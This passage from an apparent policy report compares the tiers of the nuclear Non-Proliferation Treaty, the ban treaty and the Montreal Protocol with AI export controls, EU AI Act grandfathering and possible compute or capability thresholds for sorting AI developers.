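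By December 2026 the ban treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December, though 46 other countries sent observers.

Jiji Press (2026) reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* that the conference adopted a joint declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". The parties also agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but postponed an international trust fund for victims and for cleaning up contaminated land.

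South Africa, which had proposed the compromise that made the NPT permanent, presided. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, rejected the idea that international tension justifies delaying disarmament (Africanews, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, 2026).

The ban treaty is good evidence of discontent, since 75 governments have ratified it even though no nuclear-armed state has joined. It is much weaker evidence that the NPT is losing its authority, because nearly all the ban treaty's parties are also NPT members, and joining has only added to their obligations. Participants at the ban treaty's first review conference said that it complements the NPT, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

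The states with the most to lose from a real rival to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have ignored the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Melissa Parke, who heads the campaign group that won the Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the ban, sees some indirect influence. She noted that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before the conference ended, and that France had expanded its compensation law that week. Both measures concern past tests and don't change either country's arsenal.

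### Iran and the exit clause

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It had broken its safeguards obligations, which gave it a stronger motive to leave than any unfairness in the treaty. But resentment of unequal terms can also lead a state to leave, as when Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would quit the 1922 naval treaty, which allowed it fewer battleships than Britain or the United States.

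Iran may become the second state to withdraw from the NPT. Israel and the United States began joint attacks on it on 28 February 2026. In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, but the 60-day period for negotiating a final agreement ended in August without a clear result. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in September that the government had not decided whether to leave and that its decision would depend on US behaviour (Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026)).

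Pressure to leave the NPT grew during the autumn. In September, 32 former officials called for immediate withdrawal, and in October a member of parliament said ten withdrawal proposals were under consideration (*We must not fall into the trap of building an atomic bomb*, a summary by the news site Tabnak of an article by the former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called on the authorities to discuss withdrawal (Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*). The head of parliament's national security committee said members would quickly pass a law once the leadership had decided (Kommersant's *Iran's parliament is ready to leave the NPT "in the shortest possible time"*).

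Iran had still not given formal notice by 23 November, when a foreign ministry spokesman said that it remained a party and was fulfilling its obligations (TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*). That overstates Iran's compliance. The same ministry says that since the attacks Iran cannot carry out all the inspection procedures as normal, and Western governments accuse Iran of obstructing inspectors for more than two decades.

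Iranians debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty mention its unfairness, but they mention the war far more often. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri 2026), an article from the Middle East Forum, an American think tank hostile to the Iranian government, reports that the hardline Paydari Front raised both on 24 October. The group objected to the treaty's division into haves and have-nots and said the recent wars proved Iran needed nuclear weapons for deterrence. Iranians have complained about the two tiers for decades, and the new factor in 2026 was the bombing.

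Those who want Iran to stay also argue mainly from self-interest. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on parliament's national security committee, warned that leaving could suggest that Iran was moving towards a bomb and help other countries act against it. Mousavian calls the treaty's double standards serious and long-standing, but he wants Iran to remain because leaving to build a weapon could expose it to attack before it had a credible deterrent. Both men see the three months' notice of withdrawal, and the suspicion it arouses, as reasons to stay even if the treaty is unfair.

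### What the small number of nuclear states proves

The NPT has an impressive record for a treaty that so many of its members call unjust. Almost every state has joined it. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, and nine have them now. *Three Strikes*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, credits the treaty and the wider system it supports with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states.

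It is harder to say how much the NPT limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Early forecasts are a poor guide to what would have happened without it. In 1959 the American press thought a dozen or more new nuclear powers were possible, but only two of them, France and China, had tested a weapon by the end of 1964, more than three years before the NPT. Many states that could build a bomb were already choosing not to.

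Comparing members with non-members suffers from selection bias, because governments that do not want a bomb are the most willing to promise not to build one. Suppose twenty of a hundred states want nuclear weapons, and ten of those twenty join the treaty along with the other eighty states. If the treaty has no effect, and half of the states that want a bomb build one whether or not they join, then five of the ninety members (about 6 per cent) and five of the ten non-members (50 per cent) build a bomb. Non-members are then nine times as likely to build one, entirely because of which states chose to join.

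A researcher can reduce this bias by comparing members with outsiders that have similar wealth, nuclear industries and enemies. But there are few outsiders, and the most important factor is how badly a government wanted the bomb, which it has good reason to hide. Comparing the same state before and after it joined can also mislead. South Africa dismantled its weapons before joining, so a simple comparison would make that earlier decision look like an effect of membership. Still, South Africa might have been less willing to disarm without a treaty to join.

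Cases like West Germany's show more clearly how the treaty could matter, because negotiators left records of what Bonn wanted and what it got. These cases suggest that the treaty was one part of a larger bargain. It gave undecided governments a reason to settle the question, and it gave their neighbours inspections and some assurance that the question was settled.

### Would a fairer treaty change what states do?

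Ford (2019), then the American assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, cited the West German case in a speech to NATO parliamentarians. Some Europeans had worried that the United States would not defend Europe with nuclear weapons if that put American cities at risk. A few people in Bonn thought West Germany should build its own bomb. The superpowers' compromise over NATO's nuclear arrangements let the country keep the American nuclear guarantee instead.

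In Ford's account, the settlement worked because it dealt with each government's fears. He criticised people who treat nuclear policy as a "stark morality play", and he credited the treaty with helping to prevent proliferation from making disarmament impossible. On this view, non-proliferation has to come first, because the nuclear powers will not disarm while more countries are arming. If non-nuclear states relaxed their own restraint in protest, they would make disarmament less likely.

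After the May conference, however, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their promises if the nuclear powers did not keep their own. NTI similarly argues that confidence in the treaty erodes when the bargain looks increasingly one-sided. Both statements are partly appeals to the nuclear powers, and predictions of collapse help anyone trying to persuade those powers to disarm.

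The record of which states built nuclear weapons fits the security argument better. If resentment of the tiers led states to build bombs, the loudest critics should be among the most likely to do so. Mexico, Ireland and New Zealand have criticised the nuclear powers for decades without starting a weapons programme. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which did build bombs, all faced enemies they thought might destroy them. The American and Soviet stockpiles also grew for years after 1970, and no member left the treaty in protest.

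However, Ford's case concerns a country with a powerful ally. It applies much less to countries without one, which have to rely on the treaty itself and on the good conduct of the nuclear powers. The security argument also explains only the decision not to build a bomb. A non-proliferation system also needs some members to accept stricter inspections, enforce export controls or support sanctions against an offender, which often burdens them and brings little direct benefit. Unfairness can plausibly cause losses like Brazil's refusal of new restrictions, even though Brazil has not gone back to seeking a weapon.

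The remaining disagreement is about whether such losses accumulate. NTI warns that governments could hardly rebuild the NPT today because the political conditions that produced it are gone. Dissatisfied states therefore have a good reason to stay, so we can infer little from their staying about whether they think the treaty is fair.

### An inequality in favour of the weaker side

The Montreal Protocol, whose tiers favour the countries that had used the smallest amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals, shows few of these signs of lost legitimacy. No party has left, no group of governments has written a rival treaty, and members have accepted new duties several times.

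Helping the weaker side was not enough to make a two-tier treaty acceptable to rich countries. The Kyoto Protocol favored developing countries, and the United States rejected it. The Montreal Protocol also favored them, but it gave them a delay with a fixed end, which made it easier for rich countries to accept.

The protocol's smooth record still isn't clear proof of its legitimacy, because trade bans and payments also gave governments reasons to comply. The next few years may help separate these motives, since the parties agreed on much less money for 2027–29 than their experts thought developing countries would need. If those countries still meet their HFC targets for 2028 and 2029, payment will explain less of their compliance than it does now.

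## Tiers and cutoff dates already written into AI rules

Some AI rules already sort countries or models much as these treaties do. In January 2025 the United States divided countries into three groups that could buy different amounts of AI computing power. The European Union's AI Act gives developers two extra years to bring models they released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. These rules are not treaties, so they did not need the consent of those they put at a disadvantage.

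### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office. The rule governed who could buy the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. It applied to sales anywhere in the world because American export law also covers foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

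The United States and 18 allies formed the top group, which could buy chips without limit. The list, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), included Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, but only ten of the EU's 27 members. Poland and Portugal were left out, although both belong to NATO. BIS would normally refuse licences for the bottom group, which was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The countries in between, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, could buy chips up to a ceiling.

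The White House described the top group as places with strong technology protection and interests aligned with America's, but the regulation set no criteria a country could meet to join it. A government in the middle group could negotiate a higher ceiling, though only the US government could move it up a tier.

### The ceilings and the exemptions

BIS measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a rating of their computing power. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expressed the same limits in approximate numbers of the advanced chips then on sale.

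| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | All buyers in one middle-group country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Licences after a government agreement with Washington | The same | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| Small orders | One buyer, each year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National approval | One company in one country, by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |
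| Universal approval | A company based in the top group | 7 per cent of its own computing power in any one middle-group country, 25 per cent in all of them | Depends on the company |

Because the ceiling was in TPP, a country that waited for chips twice as powerful could buy only half as many.

Exempt purchases could exceed the ceiling. Small orders did not count towards it, so thirty unrelated firms that each bought the maximum exempt amount could bring in 51,000 chips in one year, more than the country's ordinary three-year allowance. Purchases by approved companies did not count either. The allowance for one company with national approval rose in steps from about 40,000 chips in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027, more than six times the ordinary ceiling.

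An approved company had to meet American government security standards, report its chips to BIS twice a year and stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese suppliers. It also needed permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the top group. The rule therefore let middle-group countries run a lot of AI but tried to keep frontier training among the allies.

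The rule also had a cutoff date. Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards a country's ceiling, so early buyers still got the full allowance. BIS published the rule after that date, which should have prevented a rush. However, only licensed chips counted, and exporters had 120 days before they had to comply. Exports to many middle-group countries needed no licence under the older rules, so buyers there could apparently have stocked up during those 120 days without using any of the ceiling.

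### Closed models

The AI Diffusion Rule was also the first American export control on model weights, a model's trained parameters. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if their training compute exceeded a threshold. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights abroad, and BIS would normally refuse if the recipient was based outside the top group. Companies from the top group could store weights in most other countries if their facilities were secure enough.

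A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. BIS dealt with a related problem by letting the threshold rise. The control did not apply to a model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. Each time a developer published a better open-weight model, the control would cover fewer closed models.

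The rule did not restrict the publication of weights, so a company could put its best model online for anyone to download, including people in China, but it needed a licence to send the same weights privately to a Polish firm. The control would have covered almost nothing if open-weight developers had caught up with closed ones.

### The withdrawal in May 2025

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, attacked the rule as soon as it came out. The European Commission objected that the rule restricted some EU members and not others, although the EU is a single market. In its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presented the three-year schedule as a way to give companies predictability.

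The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before exporters had to start complying. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS, which had issued the rule, called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

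The government therefore abandoned the ranking four months after publishing it, and BIS never enforced it, though the rule stayed on paper until November 2026. It is unclear whether the excluded allies brought it down. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the retreat came amid protests from industry as well as from partners and allies. The presidency had also changed hands a week after the rule appeared, and the new administration might have dropped it without any protests. The clearer lesson is that the rule's legal form made it easy to abandon. One agency wrote it and could drop it with a press release, whereas changing the NPT's list of nuclear-weapon states needs the consent of all five.

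### What replaced it

BIS took another eighteen months to repeal the rule formally. It sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In the meantime, exporters could not be sure which older controls still applied. The Diffusion Rule had absorbed part of a 2023 requirement for licences to sell chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, and the decision not to enforce the rule left it unclear whether that requirement still applied. BIS eventually confirmed that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026).

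American policy meanwhile moved from rationing exports towards promoting them. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* describes a programme the Commerce Department launched in October 2025 to sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad. In January 2026 the department even loosened restrictions on China. It began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, though it capped shipments to China and Macau at half the number the seller shipped to American customers.

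The replacement for the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries to which such exports already needed licences. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes new terms for the United Arab Emirates, which exempt only transactions among approved companies. The replacement also removed the control on model weights, the small-order exemption and the two approval schemes.

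The rule mainly targets remote access. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting time on them in Southeast Asian data centres. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Systems used only to recommend products or content to customers are exempt.

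A few days before the rule came out, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centres ahead of it, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Data centres that already served such customers must get a licence within 90 days or face export restrictions, so signing a contract beforehand gained them a grace period of only about three months. Nvidia had lobbied against this rule too, arguing that limits on remote access would hurt the United States.

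In 2025 a country had to be on a list to escape the ceilings. Under the 2026 rule, a country instead needs licences for ordinary sales only if it is on a list of risky places, so Poland and Portugal can buy freely again. This offends fewer governments, but those on the list now know that Washington doubts them. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS named the five countries because of the risk that chips would be diverted to places such as China, and that the commerce secretary may add others. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which may be partly meant to show that the country can police itself.

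Israel's chip designers complain instead about their exclusion from the "authorized" status open to designers from a set list of countries. Factories therefore need a licence to pass on some of these designers' chips unless BIS has already approved the designer. An American ally can still be left off a list, though this now affects a narrower market than before.

China stayed in the bottom group throughout, apart from the concession on the H200. The line between the United States and China was much more durable than the line between close allies and other friendly countries.

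### The EU's exemption for older models

The EU AI Act sets different deadlines for makers of general-purpose AI models depending on when they put a model on the European market. Makers of models released there since 2 August 2025 must meet transparency and copyright duties immediately, while makers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reproduces the Commission's announcement, which defines these models as ones trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language. The Act adds further duties for the most advanced models.

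Every maker must eventually comply, so the delay is a grace period with a cutoff date, although lawyers call it grandfathering. The EU has since amended the Act, but the current text of *Article 111* keeps the 2027 deadline. The amended article also gives existing systems that generate text, images, audio or video a much shorter delay, from 2 August to 2 December 2026, before they must mark their output as artificial.

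How much the exemption covers depends on what counts as the same model. Developers keep training their models after release, so a model in 2026 may have little in common with the one that had the same name a year earlier. For high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, the version of Article 111 on artificialintelligenceact.eu ends the exemption when a system's design changes significantly. The paragraph on general-purpose models has no such condition.

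The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, the first and usually most expensive stage of training. Whatever the same company later builds on that run counts as the same model. If a company released a model in May 2025 and improved it through further training every few months, the latest version would still have until August 2027 to comply, even if it could do far more than the original. If the company instead released a model from a new pre-training run in 2026, that model would have to comply immediately.

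This gives developers some reason to keep building on an old model instead of starting a new one. It is also hard for outsiders to check, since a version number does not show whether two models share a pre-training run. China's claim about its reactor contracts with Pakistan was similarly hard to verify.

The rules are harder on a company that modifies another company's model. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* sets out the two easy cases. If the original and the modified version both reached the market before the cutoff, both have until 2027 to comply, and if both came later, neither gets any delay. The awkward case is an original released before the cutoff with a modified version released after it. Under the guidelines, a company normally becomes responsible for a new model if its changes used more than a third of the original's training compute. Read literally, Article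 111 would then make that company comply at once, even though it may need information that the original's maker does not yet have to provide.

Simmons & Simmons makes a good argument for the delay. Preparing to comply takes a lot of time and effort, and a company that trained a model before the rules existed may not have kept the records they require. But the delay helps only companies that had a model on the market by August 2025. Two firms with equally capable models can have very different duties if one released its model in July and the other in September. The date was also public a year ahead, so a developer with a nearly finished model could gain two years by releasing it a few weeks early.

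This advantage is smaller than the one the NPT gives the nuclear-weapon states, because a newcomer may still build and sell any model that an established company can. It also shrinks whenever an established company replaces an old model with one from a new pre-training run. Companies still selling a pre-cutoff model in 2027 gain the most.

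## Which states and firms an AI cutoff would separate today

The EU sorts AI models by the date a company put them on the market, which is easy to check but has little to do with what a model can do. An agreement that divided states or firms by capability would need a test closer to the NPT's "manufactured and exploded". Negotiators could use the compute used to train a model, the model's measured capability, the chips a developer holds, or control over chip production. Each is less visible, easier to manipulate or less durable as a test than a nuclear explosion.

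### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

Training compute is the easiest of these to write into a treaty. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates it as six operations (FLOP) for each active parameter, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model learns from. Of those six operations, one multiplication and one addition process the token, and about four more work out how to adjust the parameter. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens, according to InfoQ's *Kimi's K2 Opensource Language Model Supports Dynamic Resource Availability and New Optimizer* (2025). That comes to about 3×10^24 FLOP for the main stage of training.

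Analysts usually count AI chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outsider's estimate of what the leading companies are doing, puts the H100 at 2×10^15 operations a second and assumes that training achieves 40 per cent of that, or 8×10^14. At that rate, one chip performs about 6.2×10^21 useful operations in 90 days. A training run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 1,600 chips for 90 days, and a run of 10^26 needs about 16,000. A developer with half as many chips could do the same run in 180 days.

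These numbers are small by current standards. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, so 16,000 is about 0.1 per cent of the total. The American Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import about 1,700 chips a year without a licence, enough for a 10^25 run every three months. Its ordinary ceiling for a middle-group country, 50,000 chips, would have been enough for three 10^26 runs at once.

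If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take about 1.1×10^25 in two years, which about 1,800 chips could supply in 90 days. A year later it will take 3.7×10^24, which is below the lower threshold as well. The threefold rate is an assumption, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* claims a roughly 2.5-fold gain over Kimi K2, which the company released a year earlier. At that rate the two-year figure would be 1.6×10^25. A treaty that banned new models above a fixed threshold would therefore permit more capable models every year.

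Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI models and chips, finds that the compute used for frontier models grows about fivefold a year. It has projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold that covers only a few companies when negotiators choose it could cover dozens by the time the agreement takes effect.

### Who is above the line

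In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Its later table of capability scores, which runs to May 2026, adds Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Nearly all the compute figures are estimates, and those marked "speculative" are the least certain.

| Country | Developers with a model at or above 10^25 FLOP | At or above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | xAI; Anthropic (speculative) |
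| China | ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai; Alibaba (speculative) | None identified |
| France | Mistral | None identified |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | None identified |

DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's best-known developers, are missing from the table. Epoch estimates DeepSeek-V3.2 at 4.2×10^24 FLOP and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 5.8×10^24. A cutoff at 10^25 would have put Saudi Arabia's state oil company in the upper tier but not DeepSeek or Moonshot.

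Moonshot may have crossed the threshold since. It says its 2026 model, Kimi K3, uses 104 billion parameters at a time. If the company trained K3 on as many tokens as Kimi K2, the main training stage took about 9.7×10^24 FLOP, 3 per cent short of the threshold. A little extra data or later training would push it over. Rounding could matter too. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose, gives credit for compute reported to one significant figure, which would round 9.7×10^24 up to 10^25.

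Errors in the estimates are much larger than 3 per cent. When developers publish too little, Epoch infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure was 7.9×10^24, but the estimate was 1.5×10^25, which wrongly put the model above 10^25. Epoch also lists 22 models that it believes are below 10^25, though it cannot confidently rule out that they are above it.

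The right-hand column is probably too short. Epoch's table gives no compute figure for three 2026 models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The outside estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos is about 10^27. Developers are also publishing less. Their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's commentary on Stanford's 2026 AI Index.

A negotiator who wanted only the United States and China in the upper tier would have trouble choosing a threshold. A threshold of 10^25 would also include France and Saudi Arabia, while 10^26 would exclude China. A threshold of 3×10^25 would exclude Mistral, whose largest estimated run is 2.1×10^25, but China's place in the upper tier would then depend on a low-precision estimate of 3.6×10^25 for one old model, Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus.

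### Compute and capability come apart

The same amount of compute produces very different capability depending on who uses it and when. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, with GPT-5 set at 150.

| Model | Released | Estimated compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
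| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4, the largest known training run, with roughly 1/86 of the compute. Ordinary progress in the six months between them explains some of this, and the compute figure for Grok 4 is uncertain. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models from the same summer.

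Developers can also improve a finished model without another large run. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stages of training. These stages can be cheap. The reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek's R1 cost about $294,000 in compute, a figure quoted in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). An agreement could count compute from every stage, but its drafters would still have to decide what to do about experiments. Epoch has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final runs.

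### Testing what a model can do

Measuring capability directly avoids these problems but makes it harder to tell which firms are above the line. Suppose negotiators in May 2026 had drawn it at 150, GPT-5's score. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta would have passed with scores between 155 and 160. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (151.6) and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max (150.16) would have passed narrowly, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 (149.94) would have failed. Epoch's uncertainty range for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1, so the gap between Alibaba's and Z.ai's models is too small to show which is more capable.

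Scores on the index change between editions of Epoch's data. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.35 in one edition and 161.71 in another, a difference equal to two months of progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year. A treaty would have to freeze one version of the index, but its benchmarks would soon be too easy to separate the best models.

Governments would also argue over which index to use. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports that Stanford put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart. On Epoch's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. If China cited Stanford's figure to claim a place among the holders, Washington could refuse on the basis of Epoch's index.

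The French firm Mistral has never led Epoch's index. Poleg's chart of Epoch's data up to August 2026 shows that the United States and China account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the next closest actor would need a couple of years to catch up. France therefore belongs with the leaders on a 10^25 test but is well behind them on most others.

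A developer can game a capability test in either direction. One that wants a holder's privileges can train its model on questions like those in the test, and one that wants to avoid a holder's duties can submit a weaker version. There are signs of the first. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks, compared with private ones, understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. This would happen if developers tuned their models to the public tests, although outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

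### How far behind the followers are

The lag between open-weight and closed models matters most here, because an open-weight model is available to every state. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in their institute's previous estimate. The gap was 8 points, which would be about seven months at 14 points a year.

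Both readings are defensible, because companies release models at intervals and a follower's score usually falls between two of them. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that measuring to the next model above or the next one below biases the estimated lag in opposite directions. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), so it was five months behind if measured to Gemini 3 Pro and eight and a half if measured to GPT-5. With a cutoff date in October 2025, the choice of method would have decided whether Kimi K2.6 counted as equal to a model that a holder had by then.

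The lag also depends on the skill tested. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short hacking tasks, they matched closed models released four and five months before them. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not the best of its time. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 comparable on cyber tasks to a closed model from February 2026, four months before it, but across all subjects compared it to one from December 2025.

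Newer estimates of the gap in cyber capability are larger. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind. In joint AISI and CAISI tests, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI had warned in July that two closed models released in April had made unusually large jumps that open developers might not repeat. But the tests differ, which may explain part of the increase from four to six months.

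Kimi K3 was much closer on other work, ranking second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a benchmark of office tasks, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. The Artificial Analysis index, a rival to Epoch's, also gave a short lag in June. On that index, GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model 3.4 months older, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). An agreement focused on cyberattacks and one focused on general capability could therefore put the same company on different sides of the line.

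### Chips, and the factories that make them

Chips pass through customs and draw a lot of power, so governments can count them better than they can count computing operations. Epoch uses customs and production data to estimate which countries have them. It is harder to decide whose chips they are. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use. A test based on ownership would class Oracle as a holder and leave out OpenAI and Anthropic.

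A test based on chip use would fit better but be harder to check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab about 1 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 615,000. The estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between its own lab and its customers. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a rental contract alone can move a company across the threshold.

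The figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold in two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). A state with money and access to chips could build a large stock of compute from nothing between two meetings of an agreement's members.

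Control of chip manufacturing changes much more slowly, since a leading factory takes years to build. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. These companies are well known, and a working factory is hard to fake. Scher and colleagues rely on this concentration to track new chips in their proposed treaty, though they warn that the bottlenecks are likely to loosen the longer an agreement takes.

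A cutoff based on manufacturing, however, would sort states oddly. The Netherlands and Taiwan would be holders, although neither has a developer near the frontier, and China would almost certainly object to a treaty that gave Taiwan its own status. China's position is also changing. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least by rated performance, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This happened because official Nvidia exports paused after Washington tightened its controls. Restricting supply to keep states out of a tier can therefore give them a reason to build the manufacturing capacity that the test measures. Manufacturing is more useful for enforcing a cutoff than for defining one.

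### Firms, downloads and no explosion

The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states owned their weapons, whereas companies made more than 90 per cent of notable frontier models in 2025, by Stanford's count. France's place in an upper tier would depend on Mistral, and if an American company bought Mistral, the treaty would need a rule for whether France kept its place. A company's position can change quickly. Inflection, which is on Epoch's list, stopped competing at the frontier after Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. A similar question has arisen under the NPT only once, when the Soviet Union broke up, but companies merge, move and fail every year.

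Published weights are a harder problem, because grandfathering assumes that those outside the upper tier do not already have the restricted technology. GLM-5.2 is free to download under a permissive licence, so any state with enough chips can run a model a few months behind the frontier. AISI points out that once a developer publishes weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove the safeguards. Models at this level are already useful to attackers. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

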